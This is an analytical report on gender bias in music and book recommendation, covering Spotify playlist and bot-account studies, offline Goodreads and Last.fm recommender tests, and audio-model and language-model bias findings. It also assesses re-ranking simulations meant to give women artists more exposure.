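Under the loosest definition of a woman's song, the editors' favour towards women disappears, and in the top ten it reverses. Women's songs there were 2.9 percentage points more likely to reach the top 200 than men's songs at the same rank, which suggests that the editors had placed them too low. The 2018 paper reports this number but does not discuss it. The reversal may be because the loosest definition includes songs by men that feature a woman. These collaborations draw on two sets of fans, so the editors may have underrated collaborations rather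 than women.

Among songs ranked in the top ten, those by women alone were about as likely as men's to reach the top 200 but 3.1 percentage points less likely to reach the top 100, so the result depends on the measure of success. The top ten matters most to artists because it brings the most exposure. The clearest evidence that editors favoured women comes from ranks 11 to 20, where a higher rank matters less.

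### Do streams measure merit?

The outcome test uses streams to measure how high a song deserved to rank. Aguiar and colleagues say that they take listeners' tastes as given. If listeners pass over women's songs out of prejudice, an editor who ranks those songs lower to match will look unbiased, and one who ignores the prejudice will appear to favour women.

Even an editor who never considers gender could fail the test. Suppose a woman and a man release equally good songs, but radio stations play fewer women, so her song will get 90,000 streams and his 100,000. An editor who judges only the music will, on average, give such songs the same rank. The test would then find a bias in favour of women. To pass, the editor would have to rank the woman's song lower because a woman sings it, which most people would call discrimination.

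The researchers checked for unequal promotion in two ways. They counted only the streams from a song's week on New Music Friday, before later playlist decisions could affect them, and got nearly the same results. They also controlled for the number of followers of other playlists that had added the song, and the results again changed little. Neither check fully covers radio or advertising, which may still explain part of the apparent boost for women.

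The streaming data also have a gap, because Spotify published streams only for each country's daily top 200. About two-thirds of the entries never reached it. The researchers had to treat those songs as having no streams, so a musician with a small, loyal following would count as a failure. Some of the songs may have had a steady audience just below the cut-off.

Finally, the test covers only the order of songs the editors had already picked. If they left out good songs by women, those songs are not in the data, and the remaining songs by women could still be ranked fairly.

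### Bots and the "country music" playlist

Researchers without access to streaming data can create accounts and see what Spotify recommends. Eriksson and Johansson (2017), in *Tracking Gendered Streams*, registered 288 accounts in June 2016, half as men and half as women, with otherwise identical settings. Software made each account play the ten most popular songs on a Billboard chart for one of four genres, and the researchers recorded the account's top recommendations over several days.

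| Genre | Men | Women | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&B and hip-hop | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Rock | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Dance and electronic | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Gospel | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Of the artists recommended, each counted once, 80% were men, 15% were women and 5% were mixed groups. The user's registered gender made almost no difference. Between 78% and 93% of the accounts in each genre got nearly identical recommendations. The others got very different ones, but they were split almost evenly between accounts registered as women (17) and as men (19). Spotify recommended a few artists more often to one gender. For example, it recommended the British band Foals to 19 of the 36 rock accounts registered as women and 12 of those registered as men. With hundreds of artists to compare, some differences of this size will arise by chance.

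The experiment is good evidence that Spotify wasn't sorting these new users by gender, because the accounts differed only in gender. Real women and men may still get different recommendations, since their listening may differ. The evidence about artists is weaker, because all 72 accounts in a genre played the same ten songs, so the 288 accounts had only four listening histories among them. Whether 80% is too many men also depends on the share it is compared with. If nine of the ten hip-hop songs were by men, recommendations that were 90% men would match the accounts' listening. Eriksson and Johansson note that they didn't know the share of men among all the artists on Spotify.

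In September 2019, the country singer Martina McBride ran a simpler test by creating a playlist called "Country Music" and looking at the songs Spotify suggested for it. *Reflecting on Spotify's Recommender System* (Watson, 2019) reports that McBride refreshed the suggestions 13 times and saw 135 songs by men before the first by a woman, Carrie Underwood.

Watson's research project, SongData, repeated the test two weeks later. The first song by a woman was number 122. Six of the first 200 songs were by women, and five were by mixed groups. SongData continued until the suggestions started over, after 430 songs. Of these, 372 were by men, 40 by women and 18 by mixed groups.

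The order of the songs was a bigger problem for women than their share of the whole list. If Spotify had ordered the 430 songs randomly, the chance of finding no songs by women among the first 121 would have been about one in a million. Few people would refresh the list 12 times, so most would have seen only men.

Watson argues that if the algorithm treated everyone equally, women would appear at a steady rate throughout the list. That is true only if women's songs are similar to men's in whatever the algorithm sorts by. If it sorts by popularity, and country radio has made more men popular, men will come first even if the algorithm doesn't use gender. Spotify would still be responsible for choosing to sort by popularity, which would pass radio's imbalance on to people starting a playlist.

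A few accounts can be enough to detect this kind of fault. A new playlist contains no songs, so the recommender has little to use except the title and the user's history. McBride and SongData got similar results from different accounts, which suggests that many people who typed the same title would have seen a similar list. But we can't know from two tests how many people used the feature, what Spotify suggested for playlists that already contained songs, or whether other titles, such as "pop" or "road trip", produced the same pattern.

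### Low shares without biased editors

Women can have a low share of streams even if editors treat every song alike. If women make a fifth of new songs, and those songs are as good as men's, an editor who picks the best will give them about a fifth of the playlist. If listeners also stream women's songs a little less, an editor who wants the most streams will choose fewer of them and still pass the outcome test.

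In 2018, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how much the biases they had found on the seven playlists affected women's share of streams. Under the strictest definition, women had 30 places on those lists in the sample and would have had 63 without the estimated bias. The researchers credited each extra place with 26.8 million streams, which is probably too many for the smaller playlists. Women's share of streams in the sample would have risen from 12.4% to 14.7%. Under the loosest definition, it would have fallen from 31.8% to 31.6%, because the biases in women's favour slightly outweighed those against them.

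Playlist bias therefore explained little of the gap, and the researchers attribute most of it to the small number of songs by women on Spotify. But their calculation leaves out the feedback loop. A place on RapCaviar brings streams that train Spotify's algorithms and may help the artist's next song, so the full effect of being left off could be larger. The calculation also leaves out personalised recommendations, which editors don't rank.

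Women made up nearly 38% of American musicians and singers at the time, according to official figures, but only about a fifth of the songs entering Spotify were by women. Some of the difference may be due to who gets a record deal. ArtistDirect's *Musics Gender Parity Index Reveals Women Hold Less Than 30%* (2026) reports that women are 29.7% of the creators represented by more than 500 labels, publishers, managers and agencies. Women's share of artists newly signed by labels fell from 38.4% in 2023 to 34.3% in 2026 up to early July. Some women may also decide against releasing music because they see so few other women succeed, in which case the playlists have contributed to the shortage of songs that seems to explain why they include so few women.

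### Figures from 2024 to 2026

The New Music Friday results are from 2017, and women's presence in the charts has grown since then. WIPO's *Female artists nearly double their presence in the global charts* (2025) puts women's share of the most-streamed songs on Apple Music at 16% in 2017 and about 30% in 2024. In the United States, the USC Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Popular Music Still Shuts Out Women as Artists, Songwriters & Producers* found that women were 36.1% of the artists on Billboard's year-end Hot 100 for 2025. That is up from 22.7% in 2012, but the share has not grown since 2023.

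Spotify doesn't seem to have published a recent figure for women artists' share of all its streams. Every Noise, a website run by one of the company's data scientists, put it at 22.8% in June 2021, when women were 44.1% of listeners. On the rival service Deezer, women artists accounted for 26% of listening time in September 2025, according to RouteNote.

According to Spotify figures relayed in the That Eric Alper blog post *Spotify Champions Equity in Music as Women Artists Gain More Ground*, women were 44% of the 100 most-streamed artists on Spotify's global editorial playlists in 2024. They were only 18% of artists who earned at least $1 million from the service, up from 14% in 2017.

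The 44% figure covers only 100 artists, and women make up a larger share of the biggest stars than of less popular artists, so it doesn't show that editors support women while the rest of Spotify neglects them. Chartmetric's *Our Make Music Equal Report is Unpacking Gender Equity* (2025) found the same pattern across the wider industry, where 18% of solo acts use "she/her" pronouns but 33% of the top 100 artists do. For a fair comparison, Spotify would have to publish women's share of all editorial streams alongside their share of organic streams, as Epps-Darling and colleagues did for 2020.

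Spotify's annual lists of top artists are even shorter, so one more successful album could change any of the following counts. Frascini's *Las mujeres en la música y una brecha* (2026) counts two solo women, Taylor Swift and Ariana Grande, in the global top ten for 2026 and one, María Becerra, in Argentina's. OkayAfrica's *Spotify Africa Released Its Five-Year Report. Where Are the Women?* found none in the top five for Nigeria or Ghana.

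Since 2021, Spotify has also promoted women through a programme called EQUAL. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Spotify holt für 5. Geburtstag von "Equal" badmómzjay an Bord* that the programme has supported more than 1,400 artists in over 40 markets, and that they have had more than 50 billion streams from editorial playlists. They averaged more than 1.1 million such streams each in their first month. Some of these artists would have appeared on playlists anyway, so the totals overstate what the programme added. Spotify could measure the programme's effect by comparing the chosen artists with similar women who narrowly missed selection.

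## Goodreads and Last.fm: do recommenders repeat or enlarge gender gaps?

Outsiders can train standard recommendation algorithms on public records of what people have read or played, although they can't retrain Spotify's own recommender. Researchers have done this with data from the book site Goodreads and from Last.fm to test whether algorithms reproduce the gender mix in people's histories or skew it further. The histories come from real people, but the tests were offline, so no reader or listener saw the recommendations.

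### Repeating a preference and enlarging it

In an offline test, a researcher trains an algorithm on many people's past choices and has it produce a list for each person. The researcher then compares the share of women in the list with the share in that person's history.

Suppose a reader has finished 20 novels, 8 of them by women (40%). If an algorithm suggests 20 more and 8 are by women, it repeats the reader's preference. If only 5 are by women (25%), it enlarges the gap between men's and women's shares from 20 percentage points to 50. A reader who follows those suggestions will have read 13 novels by women out of 40, or 32.5%.

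Averages can hide what happens to individual readers. If one reader's authors are 80% women and another's are 20%, an algorithm that recommends 50% women to both flattens their preferences, while one that recommends 95% and 5% exaggerates them. The average is 50% in every case, so a good test has to measure each reader separately.

### Author gender in three sets of book ratings

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) ran such a test on books. According to the 2019 preprint, they used 1.1 million interactions from the reading community BookCrossing, 22.5 million Amazon reviews and 189 million interactions from Goodreads, where members rate books and add them to shelves.

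The researchers took authors' genders from library records instead of guessing from first names. Cataloguers are advised to rely on explicit statements or on the pronouns in official sources, such as the biography on a book's cover. Using these records avoids some of the errors of name-based tools, but it left the author's gender unknown for 42% of the books on BookCrossing, 65% on Goodreads and 71% on Amazon. On Goodreads, this was mainly because the linked records listed no author.

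Ekstrand and Kluver don't know whether the unlabelled books differ from the rest, and the possible error is large. Women wrote 37.7% of the labelled Goodreads books, but if they wrote half of the unlabelled ones, their share of all the books would be about 46%. The records also had no category for nonbinary authors.

The researchers sampled 1,000 readers from each dataset, each with at least five labelled books. Five books say little about a person's taste. Two women out of five and 20 out of 50 are both 40%, but the second figure is much more reliable. Ekstrand and Kluver therefore used a Bayesian model, which combines each reader's own count with the pattern across all readers:

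women's books read ~ Binomial(labelled books read, θ)

log-odds of θ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here θ is the reader's underlying tendency to choose women authors, μ is the average tendency in log-odds, and σ measures how much readers differ. The log-odds are the logarithm of θ / (1 − θ), so they are zero at 50%. The fewer books someone has read, the more the model pulls the estimate towards the average. With the Goodreads estimates of μ = −0.28 and σ = 1.40, a reader who has read no books by women gets a θ of about 15% after five books and about 3% after 50.

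A second equation links each reader's tendency to the recommendations:

log-odds of women in the list = b + s × log-odds of θ + random variation

The slope s measures how closely an algorithm follows individual readers. When b is zero, a slope of 1 tends to give readers their own mix back. With a slope of 0.5, a reader whose history is 80% women authors gets recommendations that are about 67% women, and a reader at 20% gets about 33%. A negative b means that a reader with an even history gets recommended more men than women.

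### Which algorithms followed readers

The algorithms recommended 50 books to each reader. The table shows the results when the algorithms counted every interaction with a book as a sign of interest, whether or not the reader liked it. The shares leave out books whose author's gender is unknown.

| Women's average share of | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the dataset | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
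| Sampled readers' histories | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| The most popular books | 48.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Lists from similar readers' choices | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Lists from books with similar readerships | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Lists from matrix factorisation | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Lists from pairwise ranking | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |

Matrix factorisation gives every reader and book a short list of numbers and predicts a match from how well the lists fit. Pairwise ranking learns to place books a reader has chosen above those the reader has not chosen.

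The four personalised methods each changed women's average share by at most about four and a half points, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Recommending books with similar readerships lowered women's share by about three points on Amazon but raised it by more than four on Goodreads. The effect depends on the data as well as the algorithm, so it is hard to call any of these algorithms biased against women in general.

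Most slopes were above 0.5, so these methods passed on much of each reader's tendency to read male or female authors. They could do this without data on authors' gender, since people who read one woman's books often read other women's books too, perhaps because they like the same genre.

In Ekstrand and Kluver's Goodreads figures, gender mix varied more across the lists from pairwise ranking (standard deviation 0.316) than across readers' histories (0.265), though the averages were almost identical. This doesn't fit their statement that all the recommenders were more consistent in gender mix than the histories. The algorithm may have exaggerated readers' preferences in both directions, or the lists may have varied more by chance.

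By contrast, when the algorithms learned only from readers' scores, slopes were small and b was negative, so the lists reduced the differences between readers and leaned towards men. On Goodreads, women wrote 36.4% of the labelled books recommended by the method based on similar readers, compared with 45.3% in the readers' histories.

This is the study's clearest sign of a recommender enlarging the gender gap, but that recommender hardly worked. Ekstrand and Kluver hid one book from each reader's history and measured how high each algorithm ranked it. The version that learned from readers' scores did about 1,600 times worse than the version that learned from all interactions. On BookCrossing, matrix factorisation trained on scores suggested only 69 different books in 50,000 recommendations, and 28.6% of the labelled ones were by women. The researchers left the BookCrossing model out of their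 main analysis because it wasn't personalising its recommendations. Booksellers would be unlikely to keep either system, but both show that a badly fitted model can heavily favour male authors.

The better results are limited evidence about Goodreads itself. The site has recommended books by algorithm since 2011, so its recommendations may already have influenced members' histories. The study also counts every place in a 50-book list equally, so it would miss any exposure women lost by being ranked lower.

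### Bias disparity on Last.fm

Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues asked the same question about music in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020). They used two sets of Last.fm listening histories, one from 2008 and a later one with more than a billion plays. They looked up artists' genders in the open encyclopedia MusicBrainz, classified bands by the majority of their members, and dropped bands with equal numbers of women and men. They could assign a gender to only 31% of artists in the older set and 27% in the newer one, and about 82% of those artists were men or mostly male bands. To limit the effect of missing labels, they excluded listeners when more than a quarter of the artists they had played had no gender label.

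Their measure starts with the preference ratio, the share of a group's chosen artists who are, for example, women. Bias disparity is the relative change in that ratio:

bias disparity = (ratio in recommendations − ratio in histories) / ratio in histories

For the reader whose list fell from 40% women to 25%, the disparity is (0.25 − 0.40) / 0.40 = −0.375 for women and (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.60 = +0.25 for men. A disparity of zero means the algorithm repeated the mix. Because the change is relative, the same shift in percentage points gives a disparity that is larger in size for a smaller group. If women fall from 10% to 5%, their disparity is −0.5, while men's is about +0.06.

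The formula also pools all the listeners in a group, which can produce a disparity even if nobody's mix changes. For example, one listener might have played 100 artists, 30 of them women, and another 20 artists, 2 of them women. Together their histories are 26.7% women. If each gets five recommendations that match their own mix on average, the combined recommendations are 20% women, and the bias disparity is −0.25. Ekstrand and Kluver's model avoids this because it compares each reader's history with that reader's own recommendations.

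Shakespeare and colleagues compared four algorithms. Two were simple baselines, one recommending the most popular artists and the other the highest-rated. The third used the choices of similar listeners, and the fourth was a form of matrix factorisation. The main experiment covered about 12,000 listeners from each dataset. For about four in five listeners, women made up less than 20% of the artists they had played.

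Every algorithm gave men a larger share of recommendations than they had in the listening histories, and women a smaller one. The most-popular baseline had the largest disparity, while matrix factorisation and the similar-listener method had the smallest. The effect was stronger for male listeners in the newer dataset and for female listeners in the older one, so the listener's gender made no consistent difference.

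Popularity bias is a likely explanation, because women were scarcer among the best-known artists. In the older dataset, they were 13% of the top fifth of artists by plays and 18% of the rest. Among Amazon's books, by contrast, women wrote nearly half of the most popular labelled titles, a larger share than in readers' histories, so a recommender that simply recommended bestsellers would have helped women authors.

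The size of the Last.fm effect is harder to judge because of how the researchers formed the lists. They hid ten artists from each listener's history and had each algorithm choose five of those ten. The algorithms were mostly sorting artists the person already played, so the test doesn't measure how many women they would pick from the whole catalogue. The most-popular baseline seems to have chosen from a wider pool, which may partly explain its larger disparity. Only 1% of its suggestions were artists the listener had played heavily, compared with 73% for matrix factorisation, and 1% is implausibly low for a choice among a listener's own artists.

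A second experiment looked at listeners who had played more than 60% women artists, only about 100 people in the newer dataset and 400 in the older one. The result reversed, with recommendations containing more women and fewer men than the listening histories. Matrix factorisation changed the mix least, while the similar-listener method pushed it further towards the majority.

Shakespeare and colleagues conclude that the algorithms spread whatever imbalance is in the data, and they found no evidence that the algorithms create a new kind of bias. The reversal supports this, but the algorithms seem to have learned only from these unusual listeners, in what the researchers call an "upside down" world. On the real Last.fm, someone who mostly plays women shares the system with thousands of people who mostly play men, and might well get fewer women than before. The study also covers only one round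 of recommendations, so it can't measure the feedback loop, which requires repeated simulation.

### What a music model hears

Unlike collaborative filtering, a system that analyzes the recording itself can recommend a song nobody has played, which might help newcomers of any gender or country. Such systems usually convert each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar recordings. If the embeddings of women's voices are far from the embedding of "hip-hop", a search for hip-hop may rank women's songs lower, even when there is no play data to disadvantage them.

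Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025), in *Beyond Genre*, looked for this in four models. They used more than 22,000 30-second previews from Deezer with labels for the singer's gender and language. To find out how a model represents women's voices, they followed three steps:

1. They chose equal numbers of songs with and without a female lead singer within each genre, so that genre alone couldn't separate the two sets.
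2. They trained a simple classifier to draw a flat boundary between the two sets of embeddings. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the women's songs, is called a concept activation vector.
3. They took other songs from a genre, balanced by gender, and counted how many fell on the women's side.

Suppose women sing 50 of 100 metal songs. If the model represents gender separately from genre, about half of the songs should fall on each side. If only 35 fall on the female side, the model represents metal as somewhat male, whoever is singing. Gebhardt and colleagues repeated the procedure with 500 vectors for each concept, training each vector on a different subset containing a quarter of the training data.

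All four models linked gender with genre, but not always in the same way. MERT, a model trained on music, associated metal, rock, hip-hop and classical music with men's voices, and electronic music, R&B and soul with women's. The other three models associated classical music with women's voices. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, matched MERT on metal and hip-hop but differed on several other genres. MuQ, which learned from audio alone, and MuQ-MuLan, which also learned from text about music, had similar associations, but MuQ-MuLan's were much stronger. This suggests that written descriptions bring in associations between gender and genre that are weaker in the sound.

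Results for Portuguese were less certain because the classifiers for most of the models recognised the language less reliably than gender. MERT and MuQ linked Portuguese with Brazilian and Latin American music, as one would expect, but MERT linked it most strongly with hip-hop. Whisper mostly kept language and genre separate, perhaps because its makers trained it to recognise speech in many languages. A Portuguese-language blues singer could therefore be harder to find through one model than another.

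These links may not all be stereotypes. Women in metal may growl or sing over heavily distorted guitars, which could lead the classifier to mistake their voices for men's. The statistical tests may also overstate the certainty of small departures from one half, because the 500 vectors share training songs and the researchers tested them on the same songs.

Gebhardt and colleagues then tried to reduce the link between hip-hop and men in MuQ-MuLan. They ranked a gender-balanced set of hip-hop songs by how closely each matched the model's hip-hop direction, and men dominated the top half. Mixing in some of the direction for women's voices steadily reduced men's share:

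new direction = (1 − λ) × hip-hop + λ × women's voices

At λ = 0 the ranking is unchanged, and at λ = 1 it is no longer based on hip-hop. The researchers report the gender mix at different values of λ, but not how well each adjusted direction still separates hip-hop from other genres, which a service would need to know before using the method. They also studied only the embeddings, so they can't show how much exposure women lose once a platform adds listening histories and popularity.

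Booklens, which Danish public libraries use to suggest similar books, draws on the creator's name as well as loans, clicks and mood tags. *Bias in book recommendation* (2026) tests it for bias by popularity and author nationality, using 10,000 books as starting points.

### Asking a language model for recommendations

Large language models can recommend artists from a written request, and they are trained on a great deal of text about who is famous. Most fairness tests of these recommenders change the description of the user. *FairEval* (2025), for example, compares the answers to "I am a fan of" an artist with the answers when the prompt also includes the fan's gender, race, religion or country. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 only basic facts about a user, such as age,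 gender or language. The models' recommendations for music, films and colleges followed gendered and cultural stereotypes. Rampisela tested prompts that include a listener's gender, age and country alongside the artists they have played. *FAIDER* (2026), which adjusts a model's film recommendations to make them fairer, also treats gender as a characteristic of the user.

These tests measure fairness to users, so they can't show whether creators get a fair share. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that better personalisation for users can widen gaps in creators' exposure.

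*Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (Kruspe, 2025) provides some direct evidence on musicians' countries. Kruspe asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral to name the "Top 100" singers, bands, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and then to add each one's country of origin. Western countries dominated, above all the United States, while Asian and African musicians hardly appeared. The lists of bands and singers were the most concentrated by country. Asking in Spanish brought in slightly more musicians from Spain and South America, and asking in Chinese brought in slightly more from China. Mixtral's lists were a little more varied than ChatGPT-4's.

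Kruspe also asked the models to rate every country's music for qualities such as creativity, complexity and global influence. Asian and African countries again scored much lower than Western ones, except on tradition, where India, for instance, did better. These ratings are closer to a value judgement than the lists are, because music can be complex without being famous.

The "Top 100" results are weaker evidence of unfair recommendation. A request for a top 100 is likely to produce famous people, and Kruspe points out that users may expect such an answer. The study has no comparison share, such as each country's share of worldwide listening, so it can't separate the model's preference for some countries from existing differences in fame. A better test would be to ask for lesser-known artists in a given style, or to give the model a listening history and see which countries the artists it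 adds come from. ChatGPT-4 and Mixtral are also old models, and newer ones may answer differently.

Tests for bias by the creator's gender seem so far to cover academics rather than artists, and they don't show the expected tilt towards men. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no evidence that language models disproportionately recommended scholars who were male, white or from developed countries. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Academic Knowledge Production* examined references that ChatGPT-4o generated in 26 research areas. Compared with the publication database OpenAlex, the model favoured papers with a higher proportion of women authors. It also favoured recent papers, which may explain part of the result if the share of authors who are women has grown.

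The same may not hold for musicians or designers. A request for a scholar usually names a narrow subject, which limits the choice to people who have published on it. Fame can influence the answer much more when the request is for "good rock bands". Recommendations may also depend on who asks. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) tests 43 language models by varying the language, location and role in the prompt, and compares the scholars the models recommend with those in the database Semantic Scholar. Researchers could test recommendations of designers or musicians in the same way, comparing them with Behance's members or a streaming catalogue.

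## Re-ranking to give women artists more exposure

Re-ranking, which reorders a recommender's list without changing the recommender itself, can narrow its gender gap. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer developed a re-ranking method after musicians they interviewed asked for more exposure for women. They and later researchers tested such methods on real Last.fm listening histories but with simulated listeners, so nobody yet knows how real audiences would respond to the reordered lists.

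### What the musicians asked for

For *What is fair?* (2021), Ferraro, Serra and Bauer interviewed nine musicians, seven men and two women, in Spanish between December 2019 and March 2020. All nine agreed that streaming platforms should promote women until listening is balanced, but they didn't want platforms to influence which genres people hear.

They differed on how to do it. One thought platforms could give women half of all recommendations, since whether a listener likes a song depends on many things besides the singer's gender. Another wanted a gradual change, because listeners might resent a sudden one and leave. A third supported quotas but thought education had to change as well.

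The agreement may be weaker than it looks. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the musicians raised the shortage of women in answer to an open question that didn't mention gender. But in their published interview guide, the question about influencing listeners includes gender and country as examples. The interviewer also knew who the musicians were, which may have discouraged some from objecting.

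Later interviews in the Netherlands found no such consensus. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) asked mostly the same questions in 14 interviews. In seven, musicians felt strongly that platforms should promote women and nonbinary artists. In five, they preferred not to select music by gender at all, even if balance was never reached. In the other two, they were undecided.

### Where the first woman appeared

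In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) first measured how an ordinary recommender ranks women artists. They used two sets of Last.fm listening histories, one from 112,291 listeners and the other from 220,444. They kept only solo artists whom MusicBrainz lists as female or male, and trained a form of matrix factorisation on the histories. For comparison, they also tested recommending artists at random and recommending the most popular artists to everyone.

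| Method and dataset | Average place of first woman | Average place of first man | Women's share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, 112,291 listeners | 7.8 | 1.6 | 25.4% |
| Matrix factorisation, 220,444 listeners | 9.3 | 1.7 | 26.3% |
| Random, 112,291 listeners | 4.3 | 1.3 | 23.3% |
| Most popular, 112,291 listeners | 1.1 | 2.7 | 32.4% |

Bauer and Ferraro (2021) say in *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists*, an article for general readers, that listeners had to wait until song seven or eight to hear a woman. The study's averages of 6.8 and 8.3 are for recommended artists, not songs, and correspond to about the eighth and ninth places because the study counts the top place as zero. When the researchers recommended individual songs, the first one by a woman was in about 26th place.

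The first woman can appear late in a recommendation list even if the recommender doesn't push women down. In the dataset with 112,291 listeners, women received 25.4% of recommendations, almost exactly their 25.3% share of past listening. Differences in listeners' tastes could explain why the first woman still appears late. Suppose three-quarters of listeners get lists that are 10% women, the others get lists that are 70% women, and the order within each list is random. Women then hold 25% of the places overall, but the first woman appears on average in place 7.9 and the first man in place 1.7, very close to the real averages.

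The results for songs also point to uneven tastes. On average, the first song by a man came in about sixth place, even though men had 71% of the recommendations. In a random order, it would usually have come first or second. Some listeners' lists probably opened with long runs of songs by women, and many others with even longer runs of songs by men.

In this dataset, re-ranking would change the gender mix of artists that listeners' own histories produce, as well as remove any distortion added by the algorithm.

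Recommending the most popular artists favoured women here but men in Shakespeare and colleagues' study of Last.fm, probably because that study included bands, many of which are popular and mostly male. Recommending popular artists was no remedy, however, because it matched listeners' tastes poorly and only 336 different artists appeared in anyone's top ten, compared with 15,194 under matrix factorisation.

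### Moving men down the list

The re-ranking method adds a fixed number, λ (lambda), to each man's position number, leaves the women's numbers unchanged and sorts the list again. In the invented list below, women start in eighth and tenth place. If a woman and a man have the same number, the woman goes first.

| Original place | Artist | Number when λ = 5 | New place when λ = 5 | New place when λ = 7 |
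|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | man | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | man | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | man | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | man | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | man | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | man | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | woman | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | man | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | woman | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Under the logarithmic weights described earlier, the women's share of exposure rises from 13% to 19% when λ is 5, and to 31% when λ is 7. The women still hold only two of the ten places because this list has no other women. A real recommender ranks many more artists, so women ranked just below tenth can move into the top ten. If the artist in twelfth place were also a woman, she would move up to seventh when λ is 7.

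A woman can pass only men who were at most λ places above her. If the first woman in a listener's recommendations is in 40th place, a λ of 7 moves her to 33rd, and the top ten are still all men. The method therefore helps women least in the lists most dominated by men.

### Simulating the feedback loop

Ferraro and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a platform kept re-ranking while its recommender learned from the results. They ran 20 rounds of a simulation on the dataset with 112,291 listeners. Each round had four steps:

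1. The model ranks artists for every listener.
2. The re-ranking moves the men down by λ places.
3. Every simulated listener plays all ten artists at the top, and the simulation adds these plays to the listener's history.
4. The model trains again on the enlarged histories.

Suppose a listener's history has 100 plays, 25 of them of songs by women. If three of the ten recommended artists in each round are women, and the listener plays each artist once, 20 rounds add 200 plays, 60 of them of songs by women. Women's share of the history rises from 25% to 28.3%, and the model then trains on that higher share.

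The researchers measured accuracy with discounted cumulative gain, checking whether each list included artists they had hidden from the listener's original history. The losses below are average losses relative to the same simulation without re-ranking.

| λ | Loss of accuracy | Women's share of recommendations, compared with past listening |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | shown only in a chart |
| 7 | 4.9% | almost 2 percentage points higher |
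| 10 | 6.7% | shown only in a chart |
| 20 | 15.0% | more than 6 points higher |

At both settings with a stated gain, accuracy fell by about 2.5% for each percentage point added to women's share of recommendations. Ferraro and colleagues favour a λ of 7, which they say achieves a good long-term balance between how high the first woman and the first man appear. Women's share of recommendations was still only about 27%, far below the half that some of the musicians had asked for.

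The gain at λ = 20 is surprisingly small. If every fourth artist in a list were a woman, moving the men down 20 places would give women six of the top ten places. Part of the shortfall arises because women are spread unevenly across lists, so many listeners have few women ranked high enough to move into the top ten. Ferraro and colleagues don't specify whether they counted women before or after moving the men. If they counted before, the percentages measure only what the model had learned, and listeners would have seen a higher share of women.

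The re-ranking had to move fewer artists in later rounds because the model had begun to recommend more women on its own. Bauer and Ferraro describe this as breaking the feedback loop. But the simulated listeners played everything they were shown, so women's share of their histories was bound to rise if the lists contained more women. The simulation is evidence that the model would recommend more women if people listened to more of them, but it assumes that re-ranking would change what people listen to. A stricter test would have switched the re-ranking off after several rounds to see whether women kept their higher places.

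### Other re-ranking rules

*Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (Bauer and Ferraro, 2023) compared three other approaches in a follow-up simulation on the larger dataset. The first moved the highest-ranked woman to first place and left the rest of the order unchanged. The second alternated women and men. The third split the men in the training data into two groups and trained one model on each group together with all the women. It then averaged the two models' scores, so that women, who appeared in both models, had a better chance of making the final list.

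Moving just one woman to the top place reduced the ranking-based accuracy score by 13%, because that place counts most. The number of correct artists in the top ten hardly changed. Alternating women and men gave women half the places and included a wider variety of women, but it reduced accuracy more. Combining the two models also added variety, but accuracy fell quickly over the rounds.

Bauer and Ferraro conclude that none of these strategies broke the loop. The position of the first woman and women's share of recommendations settled at a different level for each strategy, then stayed about the same for all 20 rounds. Re-ranking raised women's exposure in this simulation, but repeating it didn't raise it further. This casts doubt on the earlier claim about breaking the loop.

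Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, used newer Last.fm histories, from 2013 to 2020, covering 78,021 listeners and 187,471 artists. Of the artists, 21.7% were women. They tested moving the first woman to the top of the list, moving men down by 5 or 7 places, and an existing re-ranking algorithm called FA*IR. They applied each method to two recommenders, one based on matrix factorisation, as before, and the other on pairwise ranking.

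FA*IR fills a list from the top, choosing the best-scoring artist each time unless doing so would leave a protected group significantly below a target share. The researchers protected women and nonbinary artists and set the target at 50%. Moving men down 7 places improved women's exposure the most, followed by moving them down 5. FA*IR improved it the least, even less than moving one woman to first place.

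The 50% target achieved so little because FA*IR allows any shortfall that could plausibly be due to chance. With a 5% significance threshold and no further adjustments, a list could open with four men before the rule required a woman, and two women in ten places would be enough. Ordinary recommenders already gave women about that share.

### How simulated listeners choose

Real people don't play everything a service recommends. The 2024 study by Ferraro and colleagues therefore compared four models of how listeners choose from a list of ten:

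- they play every artist
- they play each artist with a probability of one half
- they go down the list, play each artist with a probability of one half, and after each one have a 30% chance of stopping
- they do the same but are 10% more likely to play men

The third model includes position bias. A listener has a 50% chance of playing the artist in first place but about a 4% chance of playing the artist in eighth, since most listeners have stopped by then. Moving a woman from eighth to first would make her about 12 times as likely to be played.

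After five rounds of choosing and retraining, the re-ranking rule had much more effect than the choice model on both the position of the first woman artist and women's overall exposure. Even a choice model in which listeners preferred men made little difference. The matrix factorisation results hardly changed from round to round. The pairwise ranking results varied more, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of this variation was random without running the computationally demanding simulation many times.

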